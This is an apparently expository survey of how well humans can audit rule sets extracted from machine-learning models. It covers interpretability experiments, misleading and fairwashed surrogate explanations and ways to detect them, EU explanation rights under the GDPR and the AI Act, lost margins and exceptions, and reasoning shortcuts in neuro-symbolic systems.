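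Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a helpful explanation. One limit concerns learning the rules. The researchers treat a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules, and estimate how many sets a group of people can search:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of predicates, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that people in the group can understand. An explanation does harm if understanding it requires searching through more than B possibilities.

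In the island game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that n was 2 for the online group and 4 for a small group of students. These estimates give limits of 1,024 and about a million possibilities. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which corresponds to about 34 billion possibilities.

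The other limit is that a rule can help only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. The researchers estimate this effort by listing the statements a person has to keep track of and counting the symbols in them. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding one legal move counts as 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer, which contains two boards, and 1 for confirming it.

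The rule "complete a line" saves a player no effort, because anyone who knows the game would look for that anyway. The rule for winning in two moves does save effort, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining each possible reply and checking whether a win is still available.

The window fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers estimated n from some of the same people whose performance it was meant to explain, and the game had only three levels of difficulty. The upper limit may also be less strict for auditors, because they can consult the rules as they work, while players had to remember what they had learned.

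### Teaching order and explanations by language models

One remedy for rules that are too complex is to teach them in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught 79 people to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a whole row, while others learned in the opposite order. Half of each group also received explanations of merging based on learned rules.

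People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting in the final test. They had also practised sorting more recently, which may explain part of the difference. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either skill. More people who learned merging first and received explanations took up an efficient method similar to quicksort. But people without explanations also changed their methods, so the explanations may not have been the cause.

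Another possible remedy is to explain the rules in plain English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do this for learned logic programs. The programs contained a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the suspect parts most evenly. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits on average.

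The researchers compared 40 people who learned from practice alone, 62 who also read explanations by language models, and 42 who read short explanations by experts. They tested everyone on circuits, water pipes and searching a sorted list. In the analyses planned in advance, neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on any of these tasks.

When the researchers later looked only at people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' explanations did not. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is better treated as an idea to test in another experiment.

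Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the fixed templates that had worked in earlier studies. Some highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to reject them. The models that wrote and judged the explanations included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are far behind current models, so newer ones might write better explanations. Researchers would still have to test those explanations on people, since the ratings in this study didn't predict what people learned.

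### Features that slow readers down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the rules themselves. Participants read rules about the preferences of imaginary aliens, and some rule sets defined new concepts. In one set, an alien counted as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing, and later lines used that word.

A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that new concepts slowed readers more than anything else the researchers varied. Length had the next largest effect, and repeating the same conditions made little difference. The researchers were surprised that readers were faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time instead of giving it a name.

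This is a difficulty for methods that shorten rules by inventing predicates. In the experiment on family relations, adding a "parent" predicate cut the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but the evidence that it helped was weak and appeared only under the hardest conditions. Rules extracted from deep networks may be even harder to understand, because each hidden predicate is a new concept without an agreed meaning.

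The 2019 study also found that participants were fastest at working out the output for a given input, slower at checking an output against the rules, and slowest at deciding whether a change to the input would change the output. They also made the most mistakes on that last task. An auditor who wants to know whether home ownership affects a loan decision has to answer this kind of question.

The form of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people understood rule sets faster and more accurately than rule lists. In a list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so understanding the tenth rule requires reading the first nine. In another experiment they describe, decision tables gave better results than trees or rules. The eight-row table for the loan model is a decision table.

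### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied both prediction and the detection of mistakes in one series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, while others saw only its inputs and outputs.

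People who saw the formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. People who can predict a model's output may therefore still miss its errors. These models were sums rather than logical rules, and participants judged individual prices, so the result may not apply to an auditor with time to examine a whole rule set.

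### What an adequate test would look like

Capture the flag is the closest of these tasks to an audit, because participants had to decide whether rules could lead to a bad outcome that nobody had pointed out to them. In a better test, researchers would plant faults in models, tell participants what each model was for, and ask them to name an input on which it goes wrong. Lucky guesses would be rare, and a program could check the answers.

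Researchers should report missed faults and false alarms separately. Suppose 50 of 100 models are faulty. An auditor who approves them all judges 50 correctly but finds no faults. An auditor who catches 25 faults and wrongly rejects 25 sound models also judges 50 correctly, but is much more useful if a missed fault could kill someone.

The test also needs a group that has no rules but can run the model on any input. Without this group, researchers can't tell whether reading the rules is better than trying the model out. Neither capture-the-flag experiment included one. Another group could have both the rules and a solver. If accuracy varies as much between people as it did in Hurley and colleagues' study, each group would need about 36 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

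The faults should be of several kinds. Readers may spot a forbidden feature at a glance, like home ownership in the loan rule, but they have to search for a gap in the rules. If the rules only approximate a network, some faults should be in cases where the rules and the network give different outputs, because nobody can find those faults by reading the rules.

The choice of participants also matters. Hurley and colleagues suggest lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to looking for cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. They also propose using a program to show people the paths that only just satisfy the rules. For instance, if a rule requires x < 4, a path that reaches 3.9 satisfies it by only 0.1. Such paths may reveal a problem that typical ones don't.

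People who know what behaviour is acceptable could also judge it without reading or writing any logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that learns a temporal-logic formula by showing a person examples of behaviour and asking whether each is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it, so the program can start with millions. One wrong answer could eliminate the correct formula, so researchers would need to measure how often people misjudge examples as well as how often they misread rules.

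## Rule sets that agree with a model but hide how it decides

An auditor who reads a surrogate's rules correctly can still be wrong about how the model decides, because the rules may produce the same decisions in a different way. Fidelity only measures how often the decisions match, so it can't detect this difference.

### Features that stand in for each other

Suppose a bank's model refuses every foreign-born applicant and approves everyone else. Nearly all the foreign-born applicants live in the north of the city, so a program that extracts rules from the model's decisions alone might produce the rule "refuse if the applicant lives in the north". The table compares the model with the rule for 1,000 applicants.

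| Applicants | Number | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born, living in the north | 195 | refuse | refuse |
| Foreign-born, living elsewhere | 5 | refuse | approve |
| Locally born, living in the north | 5 | approve | refuse |
| Locally born, living elsewhere | 795 | approve | approve |

The rule has 99% fidelity, but it is wrong about all ten applicants in the middle rows, the only ones whose decisions show whether the model uses birthplace or address. A refused applicant who believed the rule might move house and reapply, and the model would refuse them again.

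The mistake can also make the bank look worse than it is. If the model used address and the rule mentioned birthplace, fidelity would still be 99%, but the rule would wrongly imply that the bank's model uses birthplace.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule this out. They call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust a model that isn't trustworthy, or to distrust one that is. In the theorem, they assume that people judge a model by its features, wanting some to appear and others to be absent. Their proof needs only one feature of each kind, a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂, which are equal for every person in the data:

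model: answer 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: answer 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The explanation always gives the same answer as the model, so its fidelity is 100%. But it includes only the desired feature, even though the model uses only the prohibited one.

Whether the model uses birthplace or address matters even if both would have led to the same past decisions. The two may stop matching later, for instance if foreign-born families start moving south, and a law may forbid the use of birthplace even where address would give the same results.

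Real features are rarely identical, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. It gives an upper limit on how often an explanation with only acceptable features has to disagree with the model:

disagreement ≤ e + 2r + a

Here e is the disagreement of the best explanation of any kind, and r is the disagreement of the best acceptable model, which may be too complicated to read. The last term, a, is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that acceptable model must itself be acceptable. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 0.5%, there is an acceptable-looking explanation with at least 94.5% fidelity, which could mislead anyone who trusts explanations at that level.

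### Trust in a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on 47 law students, using a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They describe the students as domain experts. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and 31 said they had some familiarity with them.

The students first marked which of the 37 features in a set of American court records a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to use. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates. One of its rules rates a Black man who doesn't pay rent as risky.

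This model was itself a readable rule set, so the researchers could show it to some participants and a surrogate to others. Each of 41 students saw one version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
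| Surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | absent | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last surrogate were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. The three surrogates had similar fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

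Each group had only about ten students, so the ratio is imprecise. If 9.1% means one student in eleven, one more trusting student in that group would have cut the ratio to about five. But the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. It is good evidence that people look for forbidden words in a rule set, and that removing those words can win their trust without changing the model.

### Fairwashing

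Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the word in their title for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They studied a company that faces complaints of discrimination and answers with a rule list. Their measure of discrimination compares how often two groups receive the favourable prediction:

unfairness = |share of group 1 with the favourable prediction − share of group 2 with it|

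If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13. This measure doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct or why the groups differ.

The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each of two data sets. Adult Income comes from the 1994 American census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other contains criminal records from Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each forest, the researchers then searched for rule lists that made similar predictions but looked fairer. Among the lists with less than half the forest's unfairness, they kept the one that agreed with the forest most often.

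| Data set | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Recidivism | by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

An auditing program that ranks features by influence also gave reassuring results for the rule lists. It ranked gender second for the income model but last for that model's rule list. In further experiments on the income data, the researchers found similar rule lists for other kinds of model, including a neural network.

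The recidivism list predicts a different outcome from its model for about one person in four, and a careful auditor would reject it for that reason alone. The income list is harder to reject, because several of the honest surrogates described earlier have about the same fidelity.

Requiring high fidelity gives some protection here, unlike in the bail study. Unfairness depends only on decisions, so a rule list that matches the model's decision for everyone must have the same unfairness. With two groups of equal size and 99% fidelity, the rule list's unfairness can differ from the model's by at most 0.02. But if one group makes up only 5% of the people, all the disagreements could fall within it and affect a fifth of its members, which is enough to hide a gap of 0.13. An auditor should therefore ask for each group's fidelity separately.

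Explanations of single decisions offer even less protection, because the rule list only has to match the model's prediction for one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 cases where the income model had predicted a low income for a woman and treated people similar to her unequally by gender. For each woman, they found a rule list that made the same prediction but showed no unfairness among similar people. This matters legally because people usually ask for an explanation of their own case.

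### Using the readable model itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin reasoned that a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. The explanation is wrong wherever the two differ, and readers don't know where those places are. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

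The bail study supports the first part of this argument. Nearly all the students who read the model's actual rules rejected the model, so reading the rules worked when those rules produced the decisions.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that complex models typically perform better than simple ones. In the experiments described earlier, readable rules were about as accurate as a network on heart disease but less accurate than XGBoost on census income. Nobody has a short rule list that could replace a network for photographs.

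A readable model can also contain a stand-in for foreign birth. If the bank adopted the rule "refuse if the applicant lives in the north", the rule would be the true reason for each refusal, but the bank would still refuse 195 of the 200 foreign-born applicants. A reader would need to know who lives in the north to notice. Rudin's proposal prevents false reasons, but somebody still has to compare the results for different groups.

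### Inputs that the auditor chooses

If the bank keeps its black-box model, the auditor can test it on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in birthplace. One pair is enough to show that the model in the example uses birthplace, because it approves the locally born applicant and refuses the other. Changing only the address does not change the decision. These tests separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together in the data.

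Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six students who hadn't taken part in the main trust study ask for different explanations of the bail model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result is close to that for students who saw the model itself.

A model can, however, behave differently on invented inputs than on real ones. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a decision, run the model on altered inputs that often look unlike any real person. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers have built models that discriminate against real people but look unbiased when explained with either method. An auditor should therefore use realistic pairs of inputs and also check the model's decisions about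 real people.

### Detecting fairwashing

The same paper describes two ways to look for fairwashed surrogates. One is to collect many surrogates with similar fidelity and see how much their fairness varies. If it varies widely, a company could easily have chosen one that makes its model look fairer than it is. The other is to compare fidelity across groups, as suggested above. Neither method proves fairwashing, because any imperfect surrogate fits some groups better than others, and the paper notes that fairwashing can't be eliminated in general.

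A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a score for explanations, on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. But the test used explanations that rank features by importance, so it doesn't show whether AXE would expose a misleading rule list.

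All these checks assume that the auditor can query the real model, but a company could answer the queries with a different one. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that if the company controls the auditor's only source of answers and those answers pass the fairness test, the auditor can't detect the substitution. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the answers only show that the substitute is fair.

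Their solution is to compare the company's answers with a second source that it doesn't control, such as the results ordinary users see. The two sources may not line up exactly. For instance, an auditor may have to guess users' gender from their names, and wrong guesses make even an honest company look inconsistent. If the matching is right with probability p and the company has altered a share g of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is:

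g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p)

If p is 94.2%, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, while a company that had altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. In a test on the Adult Income dataset at this accuracy, the method had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries. The auditor has to estimate p from outside sources, because a company that supplied the figure could understate it and pass off its manipulation as matching errors.

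An auditor could also check a rule list against real decisions. A list with 90.8% fidelity would match all 50 randomly chosen decisions less than 1% of the time. The rule about living in the north would match all 50 about 60% of the time, and a list with perfect fidelity would always match them.

### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a right to an explanation of a decision appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's introduction. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the GDPR gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information.

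In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues saw a loophole in the law, which didn't say what made an explanation valid. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit rating by the company Dun & Bradstreet, and the court ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this information must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

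The company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A court can therefore see more than the customer, so giving a misleading explanation is riskier for the company.

The EU's AI Act gives people a second right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers decisions based on the output of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

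It is unclear whether Article 86 applies as of late 2026. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and no amendment postpones Article 86 by name. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the delayed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk.

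The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption, read literally, covers every private lender's system now in use, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. For now, a refused borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

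### Whether an extracted rule list would be enough

Neither law requires rules or sets a minimum fidelity. If the bank makes its decisions with the rule list, the list is the procedure it actually applies, and a short list could meet the requirement for clarity. The bank would still have to explain how the list led to the applicant's refusal. Under Article 86, it would also have to describe the system's role, for example whether a clerk could overrule the system.

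A surrogate is much less likely to be enough by itself. The rule about living in the north matches the model's decision for 99% of applicants, but it states a principle the bank never applied. It would be false to tell a foreign-born applicant that this rule was the reason for a refusal, however closely it matches the model. Even a surrogate that isn't misleading describes the model's outputs, while the Court's wording concerns the procedure that produced them.

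The Court also said that handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficient explanation, and that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can measure this without a surrogate by running the deployed model on the applicant's record with one fact changed at a time. A court with access to the model can repeat the test.

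## What is lost when a model becomes rules

A rule set can match a model's decisions, and even the reasons for them, and still leave out information the model contains. Some of this information is easy to put back, but other omissions are hard even to notice because the rules look complete.

### Margin and confidence

The loan model calculates a score, 2a + b + c, and approves anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant with only a high income scores 2, and an applicant with all three advantages scores 4. The rule "approve if a, or both b and c" approves both applicants but omits the difference in their scores. A bank that could fund only half of its approved loans would want those scores, as would an auditor looking for applicants who were narrowly approved or rejected.

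For a model this small, two more rules restore the difference. The score is at least 3 if a is true along with b or c, and it is 4 if all three are true. A credit score with 500 possible values above the cut-off might need hundreds of such rules. An auditor can also check which approvals could not be reversed by changing any one fact. This check separates approvals with a score of 4 from those with lower scores, but it doesn't distinguish 3 from 2.

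Fuzzy and probabilistic rules don't solve this problem, because their values between 0 and 1 reflect doubt about the inputs. If the bank knows all three facts for certain, both kinds of rule give exactly 1 to the applicant who scores 2 and to the one who scores 4.

They do help when the facts are uncertain, such as when a program has read them from a scanned form. Suppose a, b and c each have a value of 0.5. In product logic, a common fuzzy logic, "x and y" is xy, and "x or y" is x + y − xy. The loan rule then gives 0.625, but an equivalent wording, "a or b, and also a or c", gives 0.5625. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that fuzzy logic can treat logically equivalent rules differently, while probabilistic logic does not. Probabilistic logic adds up the probabilities of every combination that leads to approval, which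 gives 0.625 for either wording.

With 20 facts, there are about a million combinations. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines networks with probabilistic rules, can often shorten the sum by compiling the rules into a compact circuit. The calculation above assumes that the facts are independent. If the homeowners were exactly the people with long employment, the correct probability would be 0.75. The result is only the probability that the rule's conditions hold. To restore the network's confidence, someone would have to attach a number to each rule and check it against the network's scores.

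### Majority votes and rule languages

Turning a model into rules can also make it much longer. Suppose a model approves an applicant if more than half of n yes-or-no facts are favourable. A single neuron can do this, but ordinary if-then rules have to list every smallest set of facts that forms a majority, as the rules for TELL's neurons did.

| Facts | If-then rules | Conditions per rule | Tests in a decision diagram |
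|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 462 | 6 | 36 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 11 | 121 |

If a model approves applicants who have at least 11 of 21 favourable facts, any set of if-then rules that matches this model exactly needs at least 352,716 rules, one for each possible set of 11 facts. A rule that approves an applicant with exactly 11 favourable facts must require all 11, because otherwise it would also approve someone with only ten. It therefore can't cover an applicant with a different set of 11.

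The decision diagram stays small because it only has to track the running total, as with any single neuron with equal weights. An M-of-N rule, such as "approve if at least 11 of these 21 facts are favourable", is even shorter. First-order logic can express the same rule with a counting quantifier ("there exist at least 11").

Every rule language handles some functions badly. If a model outputs yes when an odd number of 21 facts are true, no single M-of-N rule can express it. A decision diagram needs 41 tests, and a set of if-then rules needs 1,048,576 rules. A huge rule set may therefore reflect the choice of language more than the complexity of the model, so a second language is worth trying. Weighted sums would also shorten the majority vote to one line, but if the language allows weighted sums of weighted sums, with thresholds in between, the result is just the network written out again.

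### Rare cases and memorised exceptions

Short rules tend to drop exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of English verbs. A language model can learn to form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "jumped", and also memorise that "go" becomes "went".

In one mathematical model, a simple rule determines most of the training labels, and the rest, called facts, are random. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so a fact looks exactly like a labelling error. The difference is in the scoring, which tests whether the trained model can recall the random labels as well as apply the rule to new cases.

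A single-layer network can't both learn a rule well and remember facts well. Larger models can, but how well they do depends partly on regularisation, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The penalty that works best for learning the rule can make the model forget some of the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested this on 6,144 photographs. The rule was to separate cats from dogs, and 1,228 pictures of cars had random labels. They refitted each network's last layer with penalties of different strengths. In a two-layer network whose first layer was random and untrained, the version that classified new cats and dogs best got the labels of a substantial fraction of the cars wrong. In a trained four-layer network, the best version still reproduced all 1,228 car labels.

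A short rule set extracted from the four-layer network could at best separate cats from dogs, because a short rule set can't reproduce 1,228 random labels. Its fidelity might be 100% on new cats and dogs, but it would be at most about 90% on the training pictures, since it would match the network on only half of the cars by chance. An auditor who measured fidelity only on new cats and dogs would not learn that the network had memorised anything.

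Extraction programs that favor short rules omit rare exceptions by design. Suppose a bank's network rejects everyone who works for one employer, and 12 of 10,000 applicants are denied a loan for this reason alone. Adding this exception to the rules would reduce their error by 0.0012. If the program adds a penalty of 0.001 for each condition and the exception needs two, the added penalty of 0.002 outweighs the reduction in error, so the program leaves the exception out. The rules still have a fidelity of 99.88%, the share of applicants for whom they match the network's decision.

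Whether dropping the 12 refusals matters depends on their cause and on how the bank uses the rules. If they come from typing errors in the training data and the rules replace the network, dropping them corrects a mistake. If the network stays in use, it will keep refusing these people, and an auditor who reads only the rules won't see it. The employer might be a trade union that someone at the bank dislikes, and an audit should find that.

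Exceptions may be worth keeping even when the rules replace the network. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) argue that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new cases that combine several rare features. A rule set that omits the rare examples could also lose this ability.

An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the cases where the rules and the network disagree, as well as the percentage. Twelve refused applicants with the same employer would be easy to notice in a list. The list also has to be drawn from enough applicants, because a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 30% chance of containing none of the 12.

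### Pictures and the network that reads them

Rules about individual pixels in a photograph are unreadable and fragile. If the camera moves slightly, nearly every pixel changes, even though a pedestrian may still be in view.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logic. Usually, a network turns a picture into named concepts, and rules turn the concepts into a decision. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' survey, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. For one picture, the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that the car should stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

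A person can check the rule at a glance, but this doesn't check the network that supplies the probabilities. For example, a solver can prove that a self-driving car stops whenever the predicate "pedestrian" is true. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians, the car can drive on in those cases without breaking the rule.

These errors can be large. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Even a network trained directly on human annotations of these concepts averaged an F1 score of only 60.3% on them. Poor annotations were part of the reason, since many pictures in which the correct action was to turn left lacked annotations for the concepts that would justify it.

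Some designs weaken the link between the rules and the decision further. A method called semantic loss uses the rules only during training, to penalise the network for outputs that break them. The finished network makes its predictions without the rules and may break one on a new picture, so an auditor needs to know whether a system applies its rules when it makes predictions.

### Names that promise too much

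A predicate's name may misdescribe what the predicate detects. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, to name parts of a program. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that such names are given without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. McDermott's test was to replace the name with a meaningless label and see whether anyone could still recognise the ability in the program.

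The test works on rules too. With the names replaced, "stop if pedestrian or red light" becomes "stop if P17 or P23". The logic is the same, but the reader now has to ask what makes P17 true.

Extracted rules often need names for neurons, and the evidence for a name can be weak. The study of road scenes, for instance, named each filter from ten images, which don't show what else activates it. The purity score that *NEUROLOGIC* uses to choose its hidden predicates can also mislead. The neuron in the earlier example, which responds to 90% of sad tweets and 20% of others, scores well. But if one tweet in ten is sad, only a third of the tweets that make this "sadness" predicate true are sad. The paper acknowledges that connecting such predicates to readable concepts in a general way remains a challenge.

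### Reasoning shortcuts

Training can produce misnamed predicates even when the rules are correct and the system follows them. Developers usually provide only the correct final answers, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so the network can learn any concepts that lead to those answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

The driving rule allows many shortcuts. A scene can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither, and the car must stop in the first three cases. In each of those cases, the network can report any of the three without changing the car's behaviour. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to label the scenes and still follow the rule, but only one labels them all correctly. More driving data of the same kind would not help the network find the correct one, because all 27 give the right answer in every scene.

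Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper describes how a network that confuses two concepts could become dangerous. Suppose a car's network reports pedestrians as red lights. The car stops for them, so nobody notices the error. The developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could now drive into a pedestrian while following its rules exactly. Even in the ordinary car, the system's explanation would be false, because it would report stopping for a red light that wasn't there.

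One study measured how far a network's learned concepts can differ from what their names suggest. In one task, networks learned from pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums. The training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The table shows F1 scores on test data.

| Task and method | Score for final answers | Score for concepts |
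|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Digit sums, DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |

The networks trained with semantic loss nearly always gave the right sum but the wrong digits. Incomplete data can't fully explain this. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on all 100 pairs, and between 83% and 100% of those that fitted the sums almost perfectly had taken a shortcut, depending on the reasoning method. Each network looked at both digits at once, so it could, for instance, swap them without changing the sum. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none of them took a shortcut.

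### Ways to remove shortcuts

Giving the network more varied tasks or examples can remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues' survey uses a data set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that processes each digit separately can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The table shows how many ways the network could read the four digits, as numbers from 0 to 9, and still get the training answers right.

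| What the network has to get right | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

A network trained on both sums and products could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither swap changes the sum or product of any training pair. The survey states, incorrectly, that the two tasks together leave only the correct reading. Adding two well-chosen sums would help more here than adding a second task. Learning both tasks together worked very well in the 2023 experiments, which used different training pairs. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% with sums alone, 37.6% with products alone and 99.8% with both.

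Labelling the concepts is the most direct way to improve them. On the driving data, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%. The score for the car's actions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%, however, so a developer who cared only about the actions would have chosen the version with worse concepts.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. A network turns each picture into a point in space. It averages the points for a concept's labelled examples to make a prototype, then assigns a new picture to a concept based on its distance from each prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a version of the even-and-odd digit task, and from 25% to 94% on a logic puzzle. The method relies on pictures of the same concept forming clusters, which is easier for digits than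 for street scenes. According to the survey, it did not prevent every shortcut on the driving data.

Other remedies need no concept labels but only remove certain shortcuts. For example, a developer can require the network to reconstruct each picture from its concepts. This discourages the network from reading both 2 and 5 as 4, because the concept 4 wouldn't determine which digit to redraw. It doesn't prevent a consistent swap, since a network that always reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 can still redraw both. On the even-and-odd task, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at 0.1% or below.

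Adding a rule is sometimes enough to prevent a network from confusing two concepts. For example, if a rule states that a red and a green light can't be on together, a network that labels a pedestrian as a red light will break the rule whenever the real light is green. This only works if the training data contain scenes with both a pedestrian and a green light, and nobody can add a rule like this to arithmetic without changing what addition means.

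*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to look for shortcuts before anyone relies on the system. The solver searches for every assignment of concepts that satisfies the rules. If it finds any besides the intended one, a repair program adds constraints until only the intended one is left. In the paper's example, four symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3, and two pairs of symbols must each add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy this. Stating that one symbol means 1 leaves two. The paper gives four, which is the number if symbols can share a digit.

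Takemura and colleagues also prove that checking for shortcuts is co-NP-complete, like checking a rule against a ReLU network, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Testing whether the rules stay satisfied when two concepts are swapped can miss shortcuts, because rotating three or more concepts can also produce one.

### What an auditor can measure beforehand

An auditor can easily measure the length of a rule set and the loss of margin. To measure the loss of margin, the auditor runs the network on many cases and checks how widely its scores vary among cases that the rules treat alike. The auditor can also list every exception in the available data, where the rules and the network disagree, but can only estimate an upper limit on how common unseen exceptions are.

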